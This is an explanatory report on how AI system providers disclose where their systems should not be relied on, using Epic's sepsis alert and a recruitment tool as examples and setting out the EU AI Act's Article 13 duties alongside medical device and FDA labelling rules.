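# Communicating When an AI System Should Not Be Relied On

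## What it means to say that a system should not be relied on

An AI system may perform well in most circumstances and badly in a few. The supplier usually knows more about those few than the organisation using the system, because the supplier built and tested it. Where a wrong output can injure people or deprive them of a right, users need the supplier to tell them where the system fails and what to do in those cases. Drug makers have long done something similar with the leaflet in the box. In the European Union, Article 13 of the 2024 AI Act will require suppliers of systems it classes as high-risk to disclose the circumstances that may lead to harm. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as recruitment tools, and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such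 as medical devices.

### A hospital alert in its first hour

Sepsis, in which an infection causes organs to fail, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, supplies a model that gives emergency and admitted patients a risk score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. A score above the hospital's threshold triggers an alert. The current version dates from 2022, and about 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed this version through 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems.

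Epic's own tests showed that the scores varied too widely to be accurate during the first hour of care if the laboratory had not yet returned a complete blood count (a routine tally of blood cells). Epic recommended discarding those scores, and Wong and colleagues did so. This excluded 9.8% of the visits with sepsis at one health system and 30.1% at another, because the patients already met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. The study's accuracy figures, which are fairly good, do not include these patients.

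Epic knew the condition under which its scores failed, but it could not know how often that condition would arise in a particular hospital, because that depends on how quickly nurses draw blood and the laboratory tests it. The hospital could find this out from its own records, but it would have no reason to look unless Epic told it what to look for. A patient who arrives already septic is in danger if the nurse takes a low score, or the absence of an alert, as reassurance. Nobody knows whether any patient was harmed this way, and Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure the effect on deaths.

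### From provider to affected person

The AI Act does not govern this American case, but its vocabulary fits. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a *provider* as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. Epic is the provider here. The hospital is a *deployer*, which uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. There may also be a *downstream provider*, which builds its system on an AI model. The model is often another company's, and the downstream provider then depends on that company for the same kind of knowledge that its own customers expect from it.

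Within the deployer, a member of staff, in this case a nurse or doctor, sees the output and acts on it. Under Recital 91, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, deployers should make sure they use a system according to its instructions, which in practice means making sure that this member of staff follows them. The affected person, such as a patient, job applicant or claimant, is at the end of the chain. Affected people have no contract with the provider and will rarely read its documentation.

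The first version of Epic's sepsis model shows why knowledge of failures collects with the provider. Its developers trained it to predict sepsis as clinicians had recognised it, at the time they recognised it, and clinicians miss cases. The company reported an "area under the curve" of 76% to 83%. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so chance would give 50%. Researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, using a stricter definition of sepsis and leaving out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. They found a figure of 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A hospital could not have worked out the training target from the company's figure alone. It could have tested the model itself, but Wong and colleagues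 point out that hospitals commonly install such tools without doing so.

Providers' figures do not always overstate performance. For the second version, Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86, and the independent result was 0.82 to 0.92. But Wong and colleagues had to cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as the source of the company's figures, and a ward manager cannot look that up.

According to Recital 93, deployers are best placed to understand how a system will work in concrete use and whom it will affect, so they can spot risks that the provider did not foresee. The blood count shows that both the provider's and the deployer's knowledge are needed, since neither Epic nor the hospital could have worked out the size of the problem alone.

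### Purpose, misuse, residual risk and automation bias

The *intended purpose* of a system is the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions, as the provider specifies them in the instructions for use, sales material and statements, and technical documentation. *Instructions for use* tell the deployer about the system's purpose and proper use. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its examples and marketing promote them. The guidelines are a non-binding draft and concern only classification, but their requirement that providers describe limits of use "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all materials would be sensible for any limitation.

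*Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside the intended purpose that may result from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Often no one is to blame for it, though the word "misuse" suggests otherwise. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a team that built a model to estimate, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The team meant it to prompt early conversations about the goals of care and palliative treatment. During a planning meeting, someone asked whether the model could also help decide who should go to intensive care. The team wanted to use a good tool more widely, and the danger was not obvious to them at first. *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies in support of the Act, notes that foreseeable misuse can be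 intentional or unintentional.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the provider has applied its safety measures. Article 9 lists these measures: designing out the risk as far as is technically feasible, adding controls for what design cannot remove, and giving deployers information. Some risk also remains after a warning. Epic's recommendation to discard the early scores removes the danger that a nurse trusts an erratic number, but the patient still has no prediction, so somebody must watch for sepsis without the model.

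*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act covers more than this, including any automatic reliance or over-reliance, and requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them remain aware of the tendency. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that this focus on providers does too little about two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context in which people work. The objection has merit, because a provider can describe the tendency in a manual, but the deployer controls the working conditions. In a hospital, for example, the deployer decides how many patients each nurse has and how long she may spend on an alert. Whether awareness of the bias reduces it at all is an empirical question.

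### Four messages

A provider that mentions a known weakness can mean several things, and readers of the documentation often have to guess which. The sample wordings below are invented.

| Message | How it might read for a sepsis alert | What the reader should do |
|---|---|---|
| The system is less accurate here | "The score distinguishes septic patients less well in specialist referral hospitals." | Keep using it, test it locally, perhaps change the threshold |
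| Do not rely on the output here without checking | "Most alerts are false. Examine the patient before starting treatment." | Treat the output as a prompt and decide on other evidence |
| Do not use the system here at all | "Disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count." | Ignore the output and do the work another way |
| The system may err | "Predictions may be inaccurate. Always use clinical judgement." | Nothing in particular |

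Lower accuracy does not by itself make a tool useless or harmful. In Wong and colleagues' study, the area under the curve was 0.82 and 0.85 at the two specialist referral centres, compared with 0.90 and 0.92 at the other two health systems, and a hospital at the lower end might reasonably keep using the tool. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) reports that a children's sepsis model fell short of its vendor's figures in two emergency departments. Yet after the departments introduced the alert, the average time to a first dose of intravenous fluid fell by 16.7 minutes. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but it is enough to show that judging a tool less accurate than advertised is separate from judging that it should not be used.

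An instruction to check a system's output assumes that staff have a way to check it, and the time and evidence to do so. For sepsis alerts they usually do, and they need to check because, at the threshold Wong and colleagues chose, between 74 and 87 of every 100 visits with an alert involved no sepsis. A one-page label that Sendak and colleagues designed for another sepsis model includes a warning against using the model's output to assign treatment automatically.

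The same label also rules out using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care "without further evaluation". The Act's term for such uses, in Recital 72, is *precluded uses*. The hospital knows from the qualification about further evaluation what would lift the intensive care ban. Without it, a reader could not tell whether the developers found that the model fails in intensive care or never tried it there.

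Unlike the other statements, the general disclaimer that a system "may err" is equally true of every output, so it gives a nurse no reason to treat one score differently from the next. If she took it literally, she would verify every score, and the tool would save no work. A *limitation statement* names a condition in which users should not rely on the system. The general disclaimer doesn't name one, so a provider that knows about the missing blood count and writes only "may err" is withholding the useful information.

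### Two hard cases

Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 patients, 50 of whom belong to one group. It is wrong for 25 of those 50 and for 19 of the other 950, so it is 95.6% accurate overall but wrong half the time for the group. Telling staff that the tool is "less accurate in this group" would be true but would greatly understate the problem. If staff can recognise members of the group, the provider should tell them not to use the tool on those patients. Otherwise, staff cannot follow that instruction, and the provider must either repair the tool or apply the warning to every patient.

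Finding the group of patients a model fails may be the harder part. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that Epic's first version did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, though a pattern across hospitals does not prove that the model misjudged cancer patients themselves. Wong and colleagues compared the second version's results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no group with disproportionately poor results. The patients whom the model failed had a slow laboratory in common, which no demographic breakdown would reveal.

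Even a test on the right group can sometimes mislead. Sendak and colleagues describe a model from Microsoft Research, published in 2015, that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk because they died less often, but they died less often because hospitals sent them to intensive care. The model might easily have passed a test against the records of asthma patients, yet sending them home based on its predictions would have taken away the care that kept them alive. An accuracy figure doesn't reveal this danger, so the provider has to state that the model should not be used to decide whether to send these patients home.

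The other hard case is an accurate system whose errors the user cannot notice. Wong and colleagues set their threshold so that the model would flag 60% of the visits with sepsis, which meant it missed roughly 2,960 out of 7,401. But because most patients do not have sepsis, 97% to 99% of the visits without an alert were free of it. A nurse who learned from experience to trust the absence of an alert would be right nearly every time. She can discover a false alarm by examining the patient, but a missed case produces no alert, so if she is told to "check the output before relying on it", she has nothing to check.

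If a system errs in 2% of cases and users catch nine errors in ten, 0.2% of its outputs cause harm. If users catch none, 2% do, which is ten times as many at the same accuracy. For the sepsis alert, a better instruction is to continue ordinary screening of patients without an alert, although this reduces the labour the tool saves. Where users have no independent evidence, a provider cannot honestly tell them to check, and the deployer must either accept the error rate or not use the system.

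### When the harm is an unfair decision

The Act covers risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, alongside risks to health and safety. Its definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, and infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. But violations of rights can be harder to detect than harm to health. If the alert misses a patient with sepsis, the patient gets worse and the ward finds out. If a recruitment tool wrongly ranks an applicant 212th, she gets a rejection without learning her score or how the others fared. The employer never hires her, so it doesn't learn that she would have been good at the job, and nobody has the information that would reveal the error.

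Her rejection may look perfectly defensible on its own. Discrimination tends to appear only when somebody compares outcomes between groups over many decisions, which the applicant cannot do. Article 26 requires deployers of many high-risk systems to inform people that such a system takes part in decisions about them. This tells the applicant that a tool was used, but not that it undervalues people with gaps in their careers. Asking the recruiter to check the output is of limited help, because he will check the shortlist in front of him and not the two hundred names below it. As with the missing alert, the error is an omission he is unlikely to notice, but here there is no deteriorating patient to reveal it.

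Accuracy is an even poorer guide to risks to fundamental rights than it is in medicine. A tool that learns from an employer's past hiring may predict the employer's choices very well, including the prejudiced ones. There is also no settled scale for how serious a given interference with a right is. CEN-CENELEC's draft standard applies the same two components, probability and severity, to health, safety and rights. But it has a separate annex on fundamental rights, with a part on setting criteria for acceptable interference, and it leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider. A provider who writes about such a risk therefore has to name the people and the decision concerned, because the employer could not tell from an average error rate, even an accurate one, whose rejections to review.

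## What the EU AI Act requires providers to disclose

In July 2026, lawmakers amended the AI Act to change when the Article 13 duty to disclose begins and which products it covers. They left the duty itself unchanged, and the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no changes to the article.

### What the instructions must contain

Paragraph 1 of the article requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. How much transparency this takes depends on what the provider and deployer need to meet their other duties under the Act. A provider therefore cannot make up for scores that nobody can interpret by supplying a long manual.

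Paragraph 2 requires instructions for use to accompany the system, on paper or in digital form. The information in them must be concise, complete, correct and clear, as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. Because the instructions are written for deployers, they may comply even if a patient or job applicant could not follow them. According to Recital 72, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should also consider the "needs and foreseeable knowledge of the target deployers".

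That knowledge may be limited. The July amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened the Act's rule on staff training. Providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A provider that uses the term "area under the curve" in writing for a recruiter therefore cannot assume that her employer has taught her what it means.

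Paragraph 3 lists the minimum contents. The examples below are invented and concern a tool that ranks job applications.

| Point | Required content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Name and contact details of the provider and any authorised representative | An address for reporting faults |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | "Ranks applications for warehouse jobs" |
| (b)(ii) | Tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and circumstances that may affect them | "Agrees with expert recruiters in 88% of comparisons, but less often if the CV is a scanned image" |
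| (b)(iii) | Circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | "Ranks people with career gaps too low, which disadvantages carers" |
| (b)(iv) | Where applicable, features that help to explain an output | "Shows the entries that most affected the score" |
| (b)(v) | When appropriate, performance for particular people or groups | "Applicants over 55: 81% agreement" |
| (b)(vi) | When appropriate, specifications for input data and relevant facts about the training and test data | "Trained on German applications from 2019 to 2024" |
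| (b)(vii) | Where applicable, help with interpreting and using the output | "A score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of doing well in the job" |
| (c) | Changes that the provider fixed in advance, at the first official check of conformity | "We retrain the model every three months" |
| (d) | Human oversight measures | "Review a random sample of rejected applications each week" |
| (e) | Computing needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | "Install updates within 30 days" |
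| (f) | Where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs | "Export the log at the end of each month" |

Every provider of a high-risk system must address points (b)(ii) and (b)(iii), because neither has a qualifier such as "where applicable". Providers must report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and the Act does not say when that is. If the tool undervalues people with career gaps, however, the provider cannot use this qualifier to leave the result out, because point (b)(iii) also requires disclosure of circumstances that may lead to a risk to fundamental rights, and this is one.

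The new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider therefore cannot easily claim that data protection law kept it from finding out about such bias.

### Lower accuracy and risk of harm

Point (b)(ii), the accuracy clause, requires the provider to state how accurate, robust and secure the system was in testing, what performance the deployer can expect, and what circumstances could change it. Robustness here means that the system keeps working properly despite errors, faults and unfamiliar conditions.

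Point (b)(iii), the risk clause, covers any circumstance that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights during intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse. The accuracy clause does not mention misuse.

Many circumstances fall under both clauses, including the missing blood count in the sepsis example, but the provider would have to write a different sentence for each clause. Epic would report under the accuracy clause that early scores vary widely without a blood count, and under the risk clause that a patient who arrives already septic may get a reassuringly low score.

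Some circumstances fall under only one clause. If a sepsis alert is less accurate in specialist referral centres but still safe to use there, its lower accuracy belongs under the accuracy clause alone. The pneumonia model's danger to patients with asthma and a recruitment tool's faithful copying of an employer's prejudice belong under the risk clause alone, because neither necessarily lowers measured accuracy. A provider that compiles its limitation statements by searching test results for low scores will miss these dangers.

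The accuracy clause refers to "known and foreseeable" circumstances, while the risk clause refers to a "known or foreseeable" one. Read strictly, "and" would let a provider leave out anything it could foresee but had not yet observed. The difference probably means little, since Recital 72 uses "known and foreseeable" to describe the circumstances that lead to risk. A careful provider will disclose circumstances that are either known or foreseeable under both clauses.

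"Known" covers what the provider has learned from tests, complaints and research. "Foreseeable" adds what the provider has not observed but could have anticipated. For example, the best mark in German schools is a 1, while in French schools higher marks are better. A German company that trained its tool only on German applications can foresee problems with French ones before it tests any. Without the word "foreseeable", a provider could reduce what it has to disclose by testing less.

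It is less clear how much foresight the law requires. The risk clause refers to the risks in Article 9(2), which are the known and "reasonably foreseeable" ones, so a court would probably limit the circumstances to known and reasonably foreseeable ones too. Article 9(3) narrows these risks to those the provider can reasonably reduce through design or adequate technical information, so a provider cannot use it to omit a warning that would reduce a risk. No court has interpreted the clause, because it does not apply yet.

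### From a circumstance to an instruction

The risk clause requires the provider to disclose circumstances that may lead to risk, but its wording does not require the provider to advise against relying on the output. A provider could write, "In the first hour of care, scores vary widely if there is no blood count", and leave the nurse to decide whether to ignore the score, wait for the next one or treat it as a rough guide.

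Other points in the same list close most of this gap. Point (d) requires providers to describe the human oversight measures, and point (b)(vii) requires, where applicable, information that enables deployers to use the output appropriately. If the only safe response to an early score is to discard it, that is the oversight measure, and a provider that doesn't tell deployers to do so has not met point (d).

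Recital 72 supports this reading. Under it, the instructions should help deployers choose the right system, understand "the intended and precluded uses" and use the system correctly. They should also include illustrative examples, where appropriate, "on the limitations and on the intended and precluded uses". Limitations and precluded uses thus belong in the same document. A provider that discloses a limitation has to consider whether any oversight measure would make the use safe in that circumstance. It should then describe that measure or, if it finds none, preclude the use. A recital helps courts interpret the articles but cannot create an obligation by itself, so the argument for explicit advice rests mainly on points (d) and (b)(vii).

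According to the recital, the relevant circumstances include "deployer action that may influence system behaviour and performance". The hospital's choice of alert threshold is one such action. Raising the threshold gives nurses fewer false alarms but causes the system to miss more patients. A provider that lets hospitals choose the threshold should tell them roughly how many more patients the system will miss.

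The general disclaimer that a system "may err" satisfies none of these provisions.

### What other duties depend on the disclosure

If the provider of the recruitment tool includes the warning about career gaps in its instructions, the warning has consequences under several other articles.

Article 11 requires the provider to prepare technical documentation for the authorities and for notified bodies, the independent organisations that check certain systems before sale. *Annex IV* lists the contents, starting with the system's intended purpose and version, and the provider's name. The version matters because a warning about one release may be wrong for the next. The documentation must also include the instructions for use, the system's accuracy for specific groups, and the foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk. An inspector can therefore compare what the provider recorded with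 what it told its customers. If the documentation includes a test in which the system ranked carers too low and the instructions do not mention it, the provider will find it hard to claim that it did not know about the problem.

Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, may now submit this documentation on a simplified form. They must still give deployers all the information Article 13 requires.

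Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limitations and to decide, in a particular situation, not to use it or to disregard its output. The warning about career gaps gives a recruiter a reason to do either for a particular applicant. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system, such as a flag on every application with a gap of more than a year. It identifies others for the employer to carry out, such as a second reading of those applications, which happens only if the employer provides the staff.

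The European Commission's text of *Article 26* sets out deployers' obligations. Deployers must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though they remain free to organise their own resources. To the extent that they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, which is difficult unless the provider has specified that data. They must monitor the system according to the instructions and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk, they must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately.

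Under Article 26, responsibility depends partly on the limitation statement. An employer that ignores the warning about career gaps has failed to follow the instructions and is itself in breach. If the provider never gave the warning, the failure is the provider's, and the employer may have done nothing wrong until it discovers the problem. Providers therefore have a reason to disclose limitations, but also to do so in a form that protects them without helping the recruiter.

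Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The European Commission's text of *Article 27* requires them to identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, "taking into account the information given by the provider pursuant to Article 13". They must also describe how they will carry out human oversight according to the instructions, and notify the authority of the results. A city council that buys the recruitment tool would have to consider carers in its assessment, because the provider has named them. The Omnibus lets the council refer to its data protection impact assessment where that already covers the required information.

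Most private employers, such as supermarket chains, do not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. That duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. However, Article 26 requires private employers to use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment they have to make.

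National governments could ask more of deployers than the Act does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public bodies, whereas the Act fully harmonises providers' duties. If this is right, a country could require its councils to examine a recruitment tool more rigorously but could not require the provider to put more in the manual.

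Finally, providers of most systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, must register them in an EU database before supplying them. The entry includes the electronic instructions for use, except for certain systems in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. A rejected applicant or a journalist helping her could therefore look up the warning about career gaps. Article 49 does not require an entry for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities must not use a system if they find that its provider has not registered it as required.

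The Omnibus did not amend Articles 14, 26, 49 or 71, which set out these rules on oversight, use and registration. But it simplified what providers must register when they conclude that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk.

### Penalties

A provider that breaches Article 13 also breaches Article 16, which requires it to ensure its high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements. Article 99 allows fines for this of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €600,000. Deployers face the same maximum fines for breaching Article 26, as the compliance company Standard Intelligence notes in its handbook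 for deployers.

Misleading an authority is a separate offence with a lower maximum fine, €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A company risks a larger fine for misinforming a hospital, which acts on the information it receives.

National authorities will do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office will supervise many systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities will still supervise AI in regulated products.

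### When the duty begins

The European Parliament and Council set two starting dates for the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Annex III systems must comply from 2 December 2027, while AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I has until 2 August 2028. The general date had been 2 August 2026. They said they moved it because standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly, and they judged that keeping the old date would raise costs too much.

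Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system supplied before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus, supplying a single unit before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of its recruitment tool in November 2027 may therefore go on selling it for years without Article 13 instructions. Software rarely stays unchanged for that long, but the exemption gives providers some reason to avoid redesigning an old system, even to fix its faults. Under the 2024 text, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

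It is not yet certain how much of Article 13 will apply to AI in products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law may replace requirements in Articles 9 to 15 because it already protects people equally well. Lawmakers have also moved machinery out of the main regime, and the Commission is to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. A medical device manufacturer planning its documentation today cannot be sure that all of Article 13 will bind it directly.

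### Standards and guidelines

Article 13 does not include a template for the instructions for use. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. If a provider complies with a standard that the Commission has referenced in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission explains that an authority that disagrees then bears the burden of proof. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including transparency and information for users.

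According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. That October, they decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a standard if it had a positive outcome at the enquiry stage, when national members and other interested parties comment on a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. If they skip the vote, they will leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, so a first edition may be published with known objections unresolved.

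One standard, EN 18286, is finished. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, meaning the procedures the company uses to make sure it complies. Such procedures can ensure that one person writes the instructions and another approves them, but they don't specify what a good limitation statement looks like.

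The other relevant standards are still drafts. CEN-CENELEC submitted the one on risk management, prEN 18228, for enquiry in May 2026. It also submitted prEN 18229-1, on logging, that month, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, dates its edition of the human oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, to September 2026 in its own *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

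The transparency part, prEN 18229-2, is the closest to Article 13 and seems to be furthest behind. Its entry in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives a draft edition dated January 2027. This suggests that the enquiry was about to open or had just opened in early December 2026, but the entry gives no opening date. The entry is also still titled "Accuracy and robustness", although its abstract describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists the same number under "Transparency", with the same abstract.

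Official guidelines do not fill the gap yet. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification. Article 96 requires the Commission to produce guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, but the Commission does not appear to have issued any. Guidelines on fitting the Act's requirements into existing procedures for regulated products that use AI are due by 1 August 2027. That is four months before the rules apply to recruitment tools and a year before they apply to those products.

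Some national authorities have started to help providers. For example, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guide to technical documentation as part of its sandbox, a programme in which companies develop systems under supervision. Providers can use the guide to learn what one regulator expects, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

### Concise, complete and foreseeable

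Until the transparency standard arrives, providers must work out how to make instructions both concise and complete. The risk clause covers "any" circumstance that "may" lead to a risk, so taken literally, the list could be endless. If a provider listed 120 circumstances in 40 words each, the list would be 4,800 words long and take about 20 minutes to read. A nurse might have to read 86 other items before reaching the one about the blood count. For a ward with 60 nurses, reading the full list would take 20 working hours in total.

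The penalties encourage providers to write long manuals. An authority can prove an omission by identifying the missing circumstance, but to prove that a manual is too long, it would have to argue about judgement and style. Each additional warning also gives the provider something to cite in its defence if a deployer makes a mistake. If authorities enforce the requirement that instructions be complete but not the requirement that they be concise, providers will write manuals that few deployers will read.

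"Complete" and "concise" in Article 13(2) are better read together with a third word, "relevant". Information is complete if it includes every circumstance that would change what a deployer does, and concise if it leaves out the rest. Different people within the deployer need different parts of it. A hospital choosing between two products needs the full list, including how each performs in specialist centres, while a nurse needs the two or three circumstances she might meet on her shift. Since the article allows digital instructions, a provider can put the nurse's circumstances first and link to the rest. Some tension between completeness and concision remains, because somebody still has to decide what comes first and may decide wrongly.

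Article 13 does not require providers to foresee every use of their systems, which would be impossible. Its risk clause covers only the intended purpose, which the provider defines, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Using a sepsis score to decide which patients to discharge first, for example, would be outside the intended purpose, and the provider would have to warn against it only if ordinary behaviour made it predictable. This limit helps providers less when a system has a very broad purpose, as with assistants built on general-purpose models. It also helps less after an accident, because almost any accident looks foreseeable once it has happened. A provider's best protection is a dated record of the circumstances it considered and why it disclosed some and not others.

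The Act also covers one way a system can end up in a use its provider never planned. An employer that turns a general text-analysis product into a tool for ranking applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties of Article 13, although it knows little about how the product fails. The European Parliament and Council therefore rewrote Article 25(2) in July 2026 to require the original provider to tell the new one, where relevant, about "known limitations and failure modes". This wording refers to failure more plainly than anything in Article 13.

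But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company can therefore rule out high-risk uses in one sentence and withhold what it knows about the product's failures. If the employer puts the system to such a use anyway, it must write the limitation statements without that knowledge.

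## What medical device, health software and US state rules require

Makers of medical devices have written limitation statements for decades, so a provider preparing for Article 13 can learn from them. Unlike Article 13, device law sorts limitations by seriousness. American rules on health software and automated decisions are worded more like the AI Act, but officials have since repealed two of the most detailed.

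### Medical devices in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, normally counts software as a device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. A sepsis alert sold in Europe would therefore already need instructions under this regulation, well before Article 13 applies.

Annex I of the regulation puts safety measures in the same order as Article 9 of the AI Act, with information for users last. The manufacturer must tell users about residual risks as limitations, contraindications, precautions or warnings. The instructions must also state the device's intended purpose together with its indications (the conditions it is for), contraindications, patient groups and intended users. Contraindications are therefore part of the description of what the device is for, and a doctor choosing a device reads both together.

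Article 7 of the regulation extends to advertising. A manufacturer must not mislead users or patients by failing to tell them about a likely risk of using the device as intended. A company may be in breach if its brochure misleads them by omitting such a risk, even if the manual discloses it.

### What a contraindication adds to a caution

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines "contraindication", a term the EU regulation leaves undefined. Under the FDA's rule on prescription drug labels, a contraindication is a situation in which doctors should not use the drug because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. The FDA's 1991 guidance on device labelling defines the term almost identically. In that guidance, a warning describes a serious hazard and what to do about it, and a precaution describes special care that the user should take.

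The magnet in an MRI scanner can disrupt some older pacemakers, so a manual can list those pacemakers as a contraindication. The manufacturer has then already weighed the risk against the benefit, and the radiographer only has to find out before the scan whether the patient has one of them. If the manual instead told her to "take care with patients who have implants", she would have to work out which implants matter and how much care is enough.

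The condition is a fact that someone can check in advance, so a hospital can also build it into its procedures, which it couldn't do with an instruction like "always use clinical judgement". For example, it can ask about pacemakers on the form for ordering a scan, or it could program its record system to hide sepsis scores from the first hour when there is no blood count.

The FDA's drug rule limits contraindications to "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities". If nobody has seen a severe allergic reaction to a drug, the manufacturer should not list allergy as a contraindication. This keeps the list short enough for doctors to take every item seriously. It also leaves out dangers that nobody has studied, whereas the AI Act's risk clause covers foreseeable circumstances as well as known ones. A strict test for contraindications is workable for device makers because they can list lesser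 dangers under other headings. Nothing in Article 13 prevents AI providers from ranking their limitation statements in the same way.

Device labels can also distinguish uses that a manufacturer has found harmful from uses it has not tested. If a company tests a device only on adults, it can list adults as the intended patients. Children are then outside the indication, but the company has not said whether the device is safe for them. A contraindication for children would mean that the company knows of a danger. A paediatrician with no better option might reasonably try the device on a child who is only outside the indication, but not if the device is contraindicated for children.

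The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug acts on the patient's body whatever the doctor believes, whereas a risk score does harm only if somebody acts on it or fails to act because of it. A manufacturer can argue that the risk of a score never "clearly outweighs" its benefit, since a doctor is free to ignore the score. This argument works when the doctor can tell that the score is wrong, but it fails for the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low risk, because nothing on the screen would have made a doctor doubt the rating. The warning against using that model to send these patients home would be a proper contraindication.

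### The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices

US law requires device labelling to include adequate directions for use and adequate warnings. For prescription devices, FDA regulations require the labelling to state any relevant hazards, contraindications, side effects and precautions. The same requirements apply to AI-enabled devices.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI in medical devices. Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*, calls it the agency's most comprehensive document yet on the subject. The draft recommends that labelling explain in plain terms that the device uses AI, what the model's inputs and outputs are, what data the developers used, how well the device performed and what its known limitations are. It includes a sample model card, a short structured summary of this kind of information.

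The draft also covers limitations not serious enough to count as contraindications, warnings or precautions. Its example is a model whose training data included few patients with a rare form of a disease. A doctor who suspects that form would want to know this, even though the manufacturer has no evidence that the model gets it wrong. Lower accuracy in specialist referral centres would be such a limitation for the sepsis alert.

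The draft is not binding, and a final version would not be either. Chen still described it as a draft in May 2026, and the FDA does not appear to have finalised it by early December 2026. An FDA agenda places the final guidance on the agency's "B-list" of documents it will publish if resources allow.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's final guidance on planned changes. Such a plan lets a manufacturer agree certain future modifications with the FDA in advance, such as retraining the model on new data, and then make them without a new application each time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, a plan includes performance requirements, as well as labelling or certain notification requirements for the changes. Retraining can remove one weakness and introduce another,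 so the manufacturer has to review its limitation statements whenever it makes a change under the plan.

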